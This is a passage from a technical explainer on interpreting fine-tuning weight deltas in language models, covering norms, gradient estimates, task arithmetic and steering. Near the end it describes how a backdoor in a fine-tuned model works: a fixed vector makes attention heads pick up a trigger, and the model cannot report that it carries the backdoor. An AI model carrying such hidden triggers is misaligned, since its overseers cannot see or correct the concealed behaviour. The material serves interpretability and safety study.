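The freedom in attention is a more serious problem, because part of a delta can follow it and do nothing. Suppose fine-tuning doubled a head's W_V and halved its W_O. The change in W_V would be as large as W_V itself, and the head's output would be exactly what it was before. Training is unlikely to produce this exact case, but some portion of a real delta may be of this kind, and looking at either matrix alone can't show how much. (An adapter that changes W_V while W_O stays frozen normally can't contain such a portion.)

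The usual remedy is to look at the change in the product:

Δ(W_O W_V) = W_O ΔW_V + ΔW_O W_V + ΔW_O ΔW_V

In the doubling example the three terms are W_O W_V, −½W_O W_V and −½W_O W_V, which add up to zero. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) analyses this product for each head, instead of the two separate changes. MLP layers have no equivalent product because the nonlinear function g sits between W_in and W_out, so the two matrices cannot be multiplied together.

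### Size and effect

After dealing with all of these ambiguities, a researcher might look for the largest changes. The standard measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a rank-1 piece, this norm is the length of the detector times the length of the writer.

However, a delta affects the model only through the vector ΔWh that it adds for an activation h. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that an adapter adds nothing for an input perpendicular to all of its detectors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) makes the same point about weights in general. The frozen later layers then determine how the added vector affects the output. The table shows four rank-1 deltas for the original umbrella model, where the Oslo question has the activation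 (1, 0, 0.5) and the cooking question has (0, 1, 0.1).

| Delta | Detector | Writer | Frobenius norm | Umbrella logit, Oslo | Umbrella logit, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 2.83 | +3 | +0.2 |
| Detector perpendicular to both activations | (−5, −1, 10) | (0, 2, 0) | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer in an entry that no later layer uses | (1, 0, 1) | (20, 0, 0) | 28.3 | 0 | 0 |
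| Weak, but a later layer multiplies its output by 100 | (0.01, 0, 0.01) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.028 | +3 | +0.2 |

The third delta is a thousand times as large as the fourth but has no effect, while the fourth gives results indistinguishable from the original's. The second delta is inert only on these two questions. On the question about packing for Bergen, which has activation (0.5, 1, 0.2), it gives a reading of −1.5 and lowers the umbrella logit by 3. A researcher can therefore call a delta inert only for a particular set of inputs.

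The size of weights is sometimes informative. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) compared the size of neurons' weights with their contribution to the output in small networks. The two were poorly related in networks with only just enough neurons for the task, but more closely related in networks with neurons to spare and in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Language models probably have spare capacity, so size may be more informative in them, but the study measured whole weights rather than fine-tuning deltas.

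Frozen layers can contribute much of a fine-tuned model's change in output. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then intervened on the output of one attention or MLP block at a time. They attribute 58.4% of the resulting changes in prediction to MLP blocks, whose weights had not changed. The adapters alter what attention writes to the residual stream, and the frozen MLPs then transform it. In other runs, they scored each layer by how much the base model's prediction changed when they zeroed that layer's attention or MLP output. These scores correlated with the layers' contributions after fine-tuning (between 0.63 and 0.89 across five adapter configurations). Measurements of the base model alone therefore predict much of where an adapter's effect will appear.

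Finding a meaningful direction in a delta doesn't establish what that direction does in the model. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts. In 41 attention heads, leading directions of the change in W_O W_V aligned with descriptions of financial concepts. No head showed this alignment when they trained on the same images with generic captions, so it clearly reflects the training. Yet accuracy stayed at 98.5% when they restored the value and output weights to their base values. When they instead kept only those updates and restored everything else, accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 13.6% before fine-tuning. The readable updates could therefore produce most of the accuracy gain, but they weren't necessary because the MLP updates could produce almost all of it alone. On a harder task, recognising aircraft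 types, restoring the value and output weights lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, so the importance of such updates can depend on the task.

### A test case: explanations and the query matrix

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) draw a conclusion about function from the size of weight changes. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They trained one version of each model on ratings alone and another on ratings with written explanations. Training with explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities.

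To find out why, Shah and colleagues measured the difference between the two versions' adapters. They computed the Frobenius norm of the difference for each of seven kinds of matrix and scaled the largest to 1. The query matrix W_Q differed most in 12 of the 18 combinations, and the MLP's "gate" or "up" matrix differed most in the other six. (Mistral's MLP has two input matrices, and the output of the gate matrix scales the output of the up matrix, neuron by neuron.) They infer that explanations mainly affect the model's ability to attend to relevant tokens and to control the flow of information through the gates.

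This inference needs several further steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the norms are for the factors A and B or for their product. In the umbrella-and-apron adapter, the two versions of B differ by a norm of 2 even though the deltas are identical, so only the product's norm would be informative.

The norms would also need adjusting for matrix size. In Mistral-7B, the query matrix has four times as many entries as the key or value matrix, so an equal typical change per entry would give it twice the norm. In all 18 combinations, the key and value differences are more than half the query difference. If the norms are for unadjusted products, the typical entry differed more in the key and value matrices than in the query matrix, which would reverse the ranking. Shah and colleagues report that the same matrices stood out after only 200 training examples, but one would also expect this if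 the ranking came largely from the matrices' shapes.

A baseline is missing too. Two adapters trained on the same data from different random starting points would also differ, perhaps most in the query matrix. A second useful comparison would be with models that Shah and colleagues had already trained on random words in place of explanations. Models trained on shuffled words from the real explanations still did better than models trained on ratings alone. If the shuffled-word models' query matrices changed in the same way, the change would have little to do with the explanations' reasoning.

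None of this would show that the query changes cause the improvement. To test that, a researcher could move the query adapters from the model trained with explanations into the one trained without them, and measure how much of the improvement the second model gains. The reverse swap would test whether the improvement requires the query changes. Even a clear result would only show which weights the improvement depends on. To support the claim about relevant tokens, the researcher would have to choose those tokens in advance and check whether the attention weights on them rise.

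Zuo and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on a different model and different tasks. They switched off the query, key or value adapters in each layer while leaving the other two on. The value adapters accounted for about 46% of the combined effect, and the query and key adapters for about 27% each. Their score is the absolute change in the probability of the model's top token, so it doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. The result is a reason not to assume that the query matrix matters most because it differs most, but it doesn't refute Shah and colleagues, who compared two fine-tuned models rather than a fine-tuned model with its base.

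### Directions that serve several concepts

Once a researcher has found a piece of a delta that affects the output, they can try to identify what its detector detects by looking for a concept that the model represents along the same direction. Prasanth K summarises the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In a space of 4096 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in absolute value. A model can therefore use far more than 4096 such directions with little interference, as long as only a few are active at once. But a detector aligned with "rain" also responds slightly to many other concepts, and several weak responses can add up to a noticeable one.

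The SVD can also split a delta into pieces that don't match what the model learned, because its detectors have to be perpendicular and the directions for the model's concepts don't. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to mention umbrellas when the activation points along (1, 0), the direction for rain, and passports when it points along (0.6, 0.8), the direction for travel. Both writers have length 1, and each raises only its own word, "umbrella" or "passport". The SVD of this delta has a first detector of about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between rain and travel, and a writer that raises both words equally. The second detector is about (0.45, −0.89), and its writer raises "umbrella" while lowering "passport". The two pieces add up to the delta, but neither is a habit the model learned.

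A matrix also has no more singular pieces than its rank, so if a rank-8 adapter has learned twenty habits in one matrix, at least some pieces must mix them. Even without the SVD, a single rank-1 piece can hold two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a piece did one thing when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. In the umbrella model, a detector might read 1.5 for rain and −1.5 for a heatwave, with a writer that raises "umbrella" and lowers "sunscreen" when the reading is positive. In a heatwave, the same piece would lower "umbrella" and raise "sunscreen".

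### Parameter decomposition

Unlike sparse autoencoders, which look for better units in the activations, parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first parameter decomposition method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, divides a network into components that add up to its original weights and trains them so that only a few are active on each example. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps that aim but builds the components from rank-1 pieces, which reduces the compute required. It also trains a function to estimate which pieces are needed for each input.

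The newest version from the same line of work, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

with a remainder that training keeps small. These pieces have the same detector-and-writer form as in an SVD, but they don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. This form could therefore represent the rain and travel habits as separate pieces.

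A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token position, from 0 to 1. It should be possible to remove any combination of pieces that score 0, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Training tests this with random removals and with removals that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible. It tests different combinations because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both would then be harmless, but removing only one would change the output, so the method counts both as necessary. Further penalties keep the number of necessary pieces low and discourage a single piece from serving several purposes.

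Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces remained in use, and each token position needed 205 on average. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. For example, one query piece and one key piece together detect the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". The attention pieces typically span several heads, which supports the view that a head is not always the right unit. In a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

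The reconstruction is still rough. With all its pieces, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces marked as necessary, it did as well as the original had after between 8% and 12%. The decomposition was also only moderately robust to deliberate damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful removals, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search may not be desirable, but divergences this large make it hard to treat the pieces as the model's actual mechanisms. A forum post announcing the method, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", which seems optimistic given these figures.

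Many different sets of pieces can add up to the same matrix, so this decomposition is also ambiguous. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) address this by decomposing activations and weights together and tying each weight piece to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrate the method on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used.

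All of these studies decompose whole networks, and no one appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a fine-tuning delta. A delta seems a natural target because removing a piece of it moves the model back towards the base model, which is a meaningful comparison, whereas removing a piece of the base weights can break the model. The pieces would only need to add up to ΔW, so a LoRA adapter could have more pieces than its rank r. A researcher could instead decompose the base and fine-tuned models separately and compare the results, but decompositions aren't unique, so the two sets of pieces might differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

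## How can the effect of a delta on one output be calculated?

The simplest way to measure what a delta does to an answer is to run both models on the same prompt and subtract their logits. This gives the total effect but doesn't connect it to any particular weights. To find how much came from each matrix, a researcher needs a formula that links the entries of ΔW to the change in the logit.

### The first-order estimate

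The formula uses the gradient of the logit. For each weight in the model, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit would change if that weight alone increased by a tiny amount. If the rate is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the logit by about 0.002. One run of the base model on the prompt, followed by one backward pass through its layers, gives the rates for all the weights.

Multiplying each rate by the actual change in its weight and adding up the results gives the first-order estimate:

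Δz ≈ Σ_m ⟨G_m, ΔW_m⟩

Here z is the logit, m runs over the matrices that fine-tuning changed, and G_m is the gradient for matrix m in the base model. The angle brackets denote the inner product, the dot product over all the entries of two matrices. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) writes the same estimate for a single matrix and all of a model's outputs. The estimate is "first-order" because it leaves out effects that depend on the square of a weight change or the product of two changes.

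In the toy umbrella model, the Oslo question has the activation (1, 0, 0.5), and the umbrella logit is the second entry of the matrix's output. The gradient's second row is therefore (1, 0, 0.5), and its other rows are zero. The second row of the delta is (2, 0, 2), so the inner product is 2·1 + 0·0 + 2·0.5 = 3, which is exactly the change the delta causes in the logit.

For a rank-1 piece with detector a and writer b, the estimate splits into two factors:

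⟨G, b aᵀ⟩ = Σ_p (a · h_p)(g_p · b)

The sum runs over token positions p. At each position, h_p is the activation that enters the matrix, and g_p is the gradient of the logit with respect to the matrix's output. The first factor measures how strongly the detector responds to h_p. The second measures how much the writer raises the logit through the rest of the network. Both factors must be nonzero at the same position, so a large delta can have no effect on a given prompt.

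The estimate is exact when the logit is a linear function of the changed weights, as it is here. Otherwise it is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same from the base weights to the fine-tuned ones. For example, suppose a neuron's function g replaces negative inputs with zero, and the neuron's input on the Oslo question is −1. A tiny change to its incoming weights leaves its activation at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero. If the delta raises the input by 3, the activation becomes 2, but the estimated effect of that change is still zero.

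The estimate also applies to one choice of next token, with the preceding text held fixed. Once the base and fine-tuned models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts.

### Logits or probabilities

The same method can estimate the probability of "umbrella" instead of its logit, but the result is often much worse. Suppose the base model has only two options when answering a weather question, "umbrella" and everything else, and the "umbrella" logit is 2 lower. The probability of "umbrella" is then 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If the delta adds 3 to the "umbrella" logit, that logit becomes 1 higher than the other and the probability rises to 0.73.

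The estimate in logits is exact again. To estimate the probability, a researcher also needs the gradient of the softmax function. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the general formula for turning a small change in logits into a change in probabilities. With two options, it reduces to

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz

For this question the formula gives 0.12 · 0.88 · 3, or about 0.31, so the predicted probability is 0.43 instead of 0.73. The estimate is too low because it uses only the slope at the start, and the softmax curve is much flatter at 0.12 than around 0.5. On the Oslo question, where the base probability was 1%, the same method predicts 4% instead of 17%. With a starting gap of 0, it would predict a probability of 1.25.

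It is therefore better to estimate the change in logits first and then apply softmax exactly. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) imitates fine-tuning this way without changing any weights. It computes the logit shift that a training step would cause and adds it during generation. The change in a single logit can still be misleading, because adding 3 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Using the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens avoids this problem.

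### When two changed layers interact

Suppose fine-tuning also adds a rank-1 piece to a matrix in a later layer, with detector and writer both equal to (0, 1, 0). Each piece adds its output to the residual stream, and the umbrella logit is the second entry of the final stream. On the Oslo question, the stream starts as (1, 0, 0.5).

The second update alone has a reading of 0 and adds nothing. The first alone adds (0, 3, 0), as before. When both are present, the first changes the stream to (1, 3, 0.5), so the second has a reading of 3 and adds another 3 to the umbrella logit, for a total of 6. The first-order estimate predicts 3 because it uses the base model's activations, on which the second update does nothing.

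Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, write out where the missing part comes from. If training changes both a layer's weights and the input that reaches it, the output is

(W₀ + ΔW)(x₀ + Δx) = W₀x₀ + ΔWx₀ + W₀Δx + ΔWΔx

The first-order estimate covers the two middle terms. The last term is a product of two changes, and in the toy model it accounts for half of the total effect.

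This makes it difficult to say how much each update contributes. Removing the first update loses all 6, because the second then has nothing to read. Removing the second loses 3. These losses add up to 9, although the two updates together added only 6.

| Method | First update | Second update | Sum | Share of the first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each one alone to the base model | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
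| Remove each one from the fine-tuned model | 6 | 3 | 9 | 67% |
| Shapley average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 75% |

Converting the effects into percentages makes each row add up to 100%, which hides the disagreement between the sums. A researcher who claims that "layer 12 contributes 67% of the effect" therefore needs to specify the experiment behind the figure. Zuo and colleagues removed adapters and found that value adapters account for about 46% of an adapter's effect, but adding each kind of adapter alone might give different shares.

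Calculating the effect of each path through the network separately avoids the problem. The path through the first update alone adds 3, the path through the second alone adds 0, and the path through the first and then the second, which represents their interaction, adds 3. The total is 6. Elhage and colleagues expanded small attention-only transformers into paths like these. However, the number of paths doubles with every changed layer, so 32 layers give more than four billion. Nonlinear functions along the paths also prevent the effects from separating cleanly.

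Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, gives each update a single number instead. It adds the updates one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. The first update adds 3 if it goes first and 6 if it goes second, an average of 4.5. The second update adds 0 if it goes first and 3 if it goes second, an average of 1.5. The averages always sum to the total effect, but computing them for many layers again requires a huge number of combinations, so in practice one would sample some of the orders.

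The Shapley value may also be unhelpful in practice, since no experiment on this model changes the logit by 1.5. A developer who wants to delete the habit needs to know the effect of a removal, and one who wants to copy it into another model needs to know the effect of an addition.

### Reading a writer through the vocabulary

A quicker method needs no gradient or prompt. The researcher multiplies a piece's writer by the unembedding matrix and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. For the toy writer (0, 2, 0), the score for "umbrella" is 2, so the piece adds 2 to that logit for every unit of the detector's reading. In a real model, a list headed by "umbrella", "raincoat" and "drizzle" would suggest what the piece does. But every direction has highest-scoring tokens, so the list is informative only if it is more coherent than the lists for random directions.

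This vocabulary readout captures only the direct effect, the part that reaches the output along the residual stream without passing through any later layer. In the two-layer example, it gives the first update a score of 3 on the Oslo question, although removing that update lowers the logit by 6. It can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose the first writer were (0, 0, 2), and a frozen later layer copied the third entry of the stream into the second. The readout would give "umbrella" a score of 0, but the piece would raise the word's logit by 3 on the Oslo question. The first-order estimate would be correct here, because the gradient is computed through the frozen layers.

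Indirect effects are probably large in real models. Zuo and colleagues attributed more than half of their adapters' effect to frozen MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues examined a representative layer of a model after reinforcement learning and found that the layer's output changed mainly because its input changed, not because its own weights did. The readout is therefore most reliable for the last few layers. It also applies directly only to updates of W_O and W_out, which write to the residual stream. The output of W_Q, for instance, only affects where a head attends, so matching it to vocabulary tokens would be meaningless.

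### The kernel view

If the first-order estimate holds throughout fine-tuning, it can also predict how training on one example affects the output on another. A training step moves the weights along the training example's gradient, so another prompt's logit changes in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' gradients. This inner product is called the neural tangent kernel.

In the one-matrix toy model, this inner product is the dot product of the two activations. It is 1.25 for the Oslo question with itself, 0.6 for the Oslo question and the question about packing for Bergen, and 0.05 for the Oslo question and the cooking question. A training step that raises the umbrella logit by 3 on the Oslo question should therefore raise it by 1.44 on the Bergen question and by 0.12 on the cooking question.

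In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether real fine-tuning fits this description. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. For each task, they inserted the delta into the first-order formula and measured the accuracy of the resulting linear model. The kernel view also requires the kernel to change little during training, so they checked whether it did. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met their criteria.

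The criterion for linearity was lenient, because the linear model had to recover only half of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Malladi and colleagues argue that the kernel view works when the prompt turns the task into something close to what the model learned in pre-training, so that little has to change. One failure was a question-sorting task whose prompt was a single colon. Teaching a model an unusual habit may be more like that failure than the successes, although they did not test this.

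### Adding and subtracting deltas

Another line of work adds and subtracts weight deltas. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call these deltas task vectors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a multiple of the delta from the original model lowered its share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity.

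Changes in probability can make an effect look much more lopsided than it does in log-odds, which behave more like logits. Here, changes of 52 percentage points in one direction and 4 in the other correspond to log-odds changes of +3.3 and −1.8. The comparison is rough, because the multiple was chosen by testing on held-out data and the toxicity of a whole output is not the logit of one token.

Adding deltas also worked. With two deltas added, the image-and-caption model CLIP reached on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. With all eight added, it reached 91.2%.

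Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that fine-tuning was not roughly linear for CLIP, contrary to what such results suggested. They inserted the summed deltas into the first-order formula. For the smallest model, this gave an average accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the real network and 48.4% before fine-tuning, so the linear part recovered about 38% of the gain. For the largest model, it recovered about 52%.

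Their alternative explanation is weight disentanglement. Each delta changes the output only on its own task's inputs, so deltas for different tasks don't interfere, even if each one's effect is strongly nonlinear. For example, an umbrella delta that acts only on weather questions and an apron delta that acts only on cooking questions could be added safely. Randomly initialised networks lacked this property, so it seems to come from pre-training. It also weakened when they scaled the deltas beyond their original size. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) links disentanglement to the angles between weight vectors and finds that a training method that brings these vectors closer to perpendicular improves task arithmetic.

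*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of task arithmetic to a different condition, that a model's loss stays low along the straight line between its base and fine-tuned weights. This condition is also weaker than linearity, because the logits can be far from linear along that line while the loss stays low. The success of task arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that the first-order estimate is accurate.

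### Newer tests of linearity

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) report the most direct recent test of gradient-based prediction in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*. For 100 factual prompts, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit in Qwen3-4B with respect to the weights of layer 10 only. They then moved those weights along the gradient by steps of different lengths and compared the predicted and actual changes in the logit. The fit was nearly perfect up to a length of 0.001 and still good at 0.01, where the slope between predicted and actual changes was 0.89. At 0.1, the slope fell to 0.21 and the prediction accounted for only 19% of the variation between prompts.

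These lengths can't be used directly as limits for fine-tuning. A step along the gradient changes that logit fastest, so a delta of the same length in another direction would usually have less effect. The test also changed only one layer, so there were no interactions between changed layers.

Chang and colleagues also found an unwelcome consequence of the estimate. Using the last layer and the output matrix, they compared the gradients for the same answer after pairs of prompts like "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". The cosine similarity was about 0.85 in Qwen3-4B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B, so a small update that makes "Paris" more likely after the first prompt will usually make it more likely after the second. Similarly, teaching a model to recommend umbrellas might make "umbrella" more likely after "You won't need an".

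For whole fine-tuning runs, the evidence is mixed. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA adapters and compared it to a linear version that they trained in parallel. On a film-review task, the KL divergence between the two was 0.54. This is not a small discrepancy, since the base and fine-tuned umbrella models differed by 0.33 on the Oslo question. Penalizing movement away from the base weights reduced the divergence to 0.43 with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty reduced it to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

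Larger models may be closer to linear. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors for four models on the film-review task and a coin-flip puzzle. The errors were 0.0065 to 0.018 for the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 0.0007 to 0.0015 for those with 13 and 34 billion. The models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

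Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers seems to produce especially regular changes. Wang and colleagues tracked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that both the weights and the log-probabilities of tokens changed almost linearly during training. A straight line typically accounted for around 80% of a weight's variation over time, compared with around 40% in supervised fine-tuning. In the layer they examined, the product term ΔWΔx was negligible, unlike in the toy model. Tripling the delta from the first 300 training steps improved the model, but scaling it further reduced accuracy.

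This is linearity over training time, which is related to the first-order estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the gradient at the base weights may differ from the average slope of the whole path. The regularity was also weaker in supervised fine-tuning, which is how the umbrella model was trained. None of these experiments tests the estimate on a whole delta that gives a large model a new habit in open-ended conversation. For such a delta, it seems safest to use the estimate to find candidate matrices and then measure their effects by intervention.

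### Weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025) used arithmetic on deltas to change a model's general tendencies, such as how readily it flatters the user. They fine-tuned one LoRA copy of a model on answers that show the trait and another on answers that show its opposite. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a direction in weight space. The subtraction should largely cancel whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the training answers. They could then add a multiple of that direction to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it.

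They compared this with activation steering, which uses steering vectors. On flattery tests unlike the training data, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. When they steered models towards "evil" choices, activation steering produced more mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. In another test, they trained a model never to refuse mathematics questions, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not.

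One plausible reason is that the effect of a weight change can depend on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every prompt.

The side effects are less certain. Fierro and Roger checked them only with narrow multiple-choice tests and note that broader tests of the models' abilities would be needed. In an informal replication, another researcher tried to make a model give less weight to authority in moral judgements. Weight steering shifted judgements about care 55% as much as judgements about authority, compared with 89% for steering with a difference of average activations. However, weight steering was weaker overall, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

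### Scaling a delta from 0 to 1

A researcher can check linearity on a particular prompt without computing any gradients. Multiply the delta by a number s, run the model at s = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and plot the logit difference of interest. With a LoRA adapter, this only requires multiplying α by s. (Multiplying both A and B by s would scale the delta by s² and bend the curve artificially.)

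With only the first update, the toy model's umbrella logit rises linearly, by 3s. With both updates, it rises by 3s + 3s². At half strength the rise is 2.25, less than half the full-strength rise of 6. The slope at s = 0 is 3, the same as the first-order estimate, so the estimate leaves out the 3s² term that bends the curve.

*BUMP* (2026) defines the same comparison for two classifiers trained from different random starting points. It compares the logits of a model with averaged weights with the average of the two models' logits. The choice of quantity also matters. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) finds that loss changes smoothly between the base and post-trained versions of a model, but a smooth curve isn't necessarily straight, and averaging over many tokens can hide large bends in individual logits.

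A straight line also doesn't prove that the layers act independently. If one pair of layers had an interaction of +3 and another pair −3, the two would cancel at every value of s. Scaling the layers' updates separately can reveal these interactions. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) scales two whole deltas of Llama-2-7B over a grid of strengths, and the same design works for two layers of one delta. For the toy model, the four corners of the grid are enough. The umbrella logit rises by 0 with both updates off, 3 with only the first on, 0 with only the second on, and 6 with both on, so the interaction is 6 − 3 − 0 = 3.

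## When does a delta act as a constant push on the activations?

A weight delta acts as a constant push if it adds nearly the same vector to the activations on every input. This is the simplest mechanistic hypothesis about a delta. If it held, the vector and the layer where it is added would explain the whole delta, and a developer could replace the adapter with a steering vector. The hypothesis is false for the toy umbrella delta, which raises the umbrella logit by 3 on the Oslo question but by only 0.2 on the cooking question. It is much closer to true for some adapters in real models.

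### How a low-rank update can add the same vector everywhere

Let μ be the average activation over all inputs. The vector that the delta adds on any one input then splits into two parts:

ΔWh = ΔWμ + ΔW(h − μ)

The first part is the same on every input, whatever the delta's rank. The delta acts as a constant push if this part is much larger than the second. For a rank-1 piece, that happens when the detector points mostly along μ and is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which inputs vary.

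Ordinary training can easily produce such a detector, because activations in language models tend to share a large component. Suppose the umbrella model's activations have a fourth entry that equals 2 on every input, so that the Oslo question gives (1, 0, 0.5, 2) and the cooking question gives (0, 1, 0.1, 2). The dot product with the Oslo activation is then 5.25 for the Oslo question and 4.05 for the cooking question. By the kernel argument, a training step that raises the umbrella logit by 3 on the Oslo question also raises it by 2.3 on the cooking question. Without the shared entry, it would raise it by only 0.12 on the cooking question. The training data doesn't correct this, because it contains only weather questions and the push is appropriate for all of them.

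A perfectly constant push would raise the umbrella logit by 3 on cooking questions too, but the model would still rarely mention umbrellas in recipes. If the base model gives the word a 1 in 10,000 chance in the middle of a soup recipe, the push raises it to about 1 in 500. Someone reading a few dozen replies would probably miss that change, so it is better to check for the push in the logits.

### Out-of-context reasoning

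Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested the hypothesis on models that use information scattered through their fine-tuning data to answer questions unlike anything in that data. This is called out-of-context reasoning. In the Locations task, the training examples give distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities, and the model then has to name the city and answer other questions about it. In the Functions task, the model learns to predict the outputs of a Python function that has a meaningless name and computes, for example, 3x + 2. It then has to describe the function. In a third task, the model learns always to choose the riskier (or always the safer) of two options, and is then asked about its attitude to risk.

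They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B, either in all layers or only on the output matrix of a single layer. A single layer was enough, and the best one was layer 22 for risk, layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 and layer 15 for Tokyo. On Functions and Locations, the adapters that covered all layers hardly generalised, probably because they overfitted.

Next, they recorded the vectors that each single-layer adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. This is striking because a rank-64 adapter could have used 64 independent directions. But it doesn't show that the push is constant, because cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value ignores sign. The toy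 umbrella delta would also score 1, because it adds multiples of the same writer on the Oslo and cooking questions.

A better test is to switch the adapter off and add one fixed vector instead. Wang and colleagues computed this vector either as the first principal component of the adapter's output vectors (the direction along which they vary most) or as the average of those vectors after scaling each to length 1. They set its length based on the adapter's typical output. On the Functions task, these vectors induced out-of-context reasoning in early layers, though less reliably than the adapter did.

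They also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks. For Functions and Locations, however, they added the vector only at the codename's tokens. They therefore supplied part of the condition for applying the push themselves, so the result doesn't show that the same push at every token would have worked.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the relevant concept, and that fine-tuning only has to push the activations towards it. The "safe" vector gives this some support, since its closest tokens in the unembedding matrix included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, though also "clarinet". The Tokyo vector gave nothing recognisable. Vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points had low cosine similarity with one another, and were also unlike the obvious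 candidate, the activation for the real concept minus the activation for the codename. Many different pushes can evidently produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works doesn't identify the one that an adapter uses.

### A constant vector behind a conditional behaviour

The most surprising result concerns a fourth task, a backdoor. Here the model learns to choose the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger and the safe option otherwise. One would expect this to need a delta that responds to the trigger. Yet a single trained vector, which Wang and colleagues added at the last token of every prompt, gave nearly perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. (Neither the vector nor a LoRA adapter enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, so the task failed as a case of out-of-context reasoning.)

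The likely explanation lies in the attention scores, which are (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) for the last position i and an earlier position j. Adding a fixed vector v to x_i changes the score by

(W_Q v) · (W_K x_j)

The vector v is the same on every prompt, but this term also depends on x_j. If W_Q v matches the trigger's key, the head attends to the trigger whenever it is present and copies information from it that favours the risky option. When the trigger is absent, the head has no matching key to attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the last token's queries to their base-model values while leaving the vector in place. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it fits the explanation well.

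Conditional behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the delta is conditional. The umbrella model's delta could add the same vector for every input, and the model would still recommend umbrellas only on weather questions if the frozen layers used that vector only on those questions.

### Models that describe their own habits

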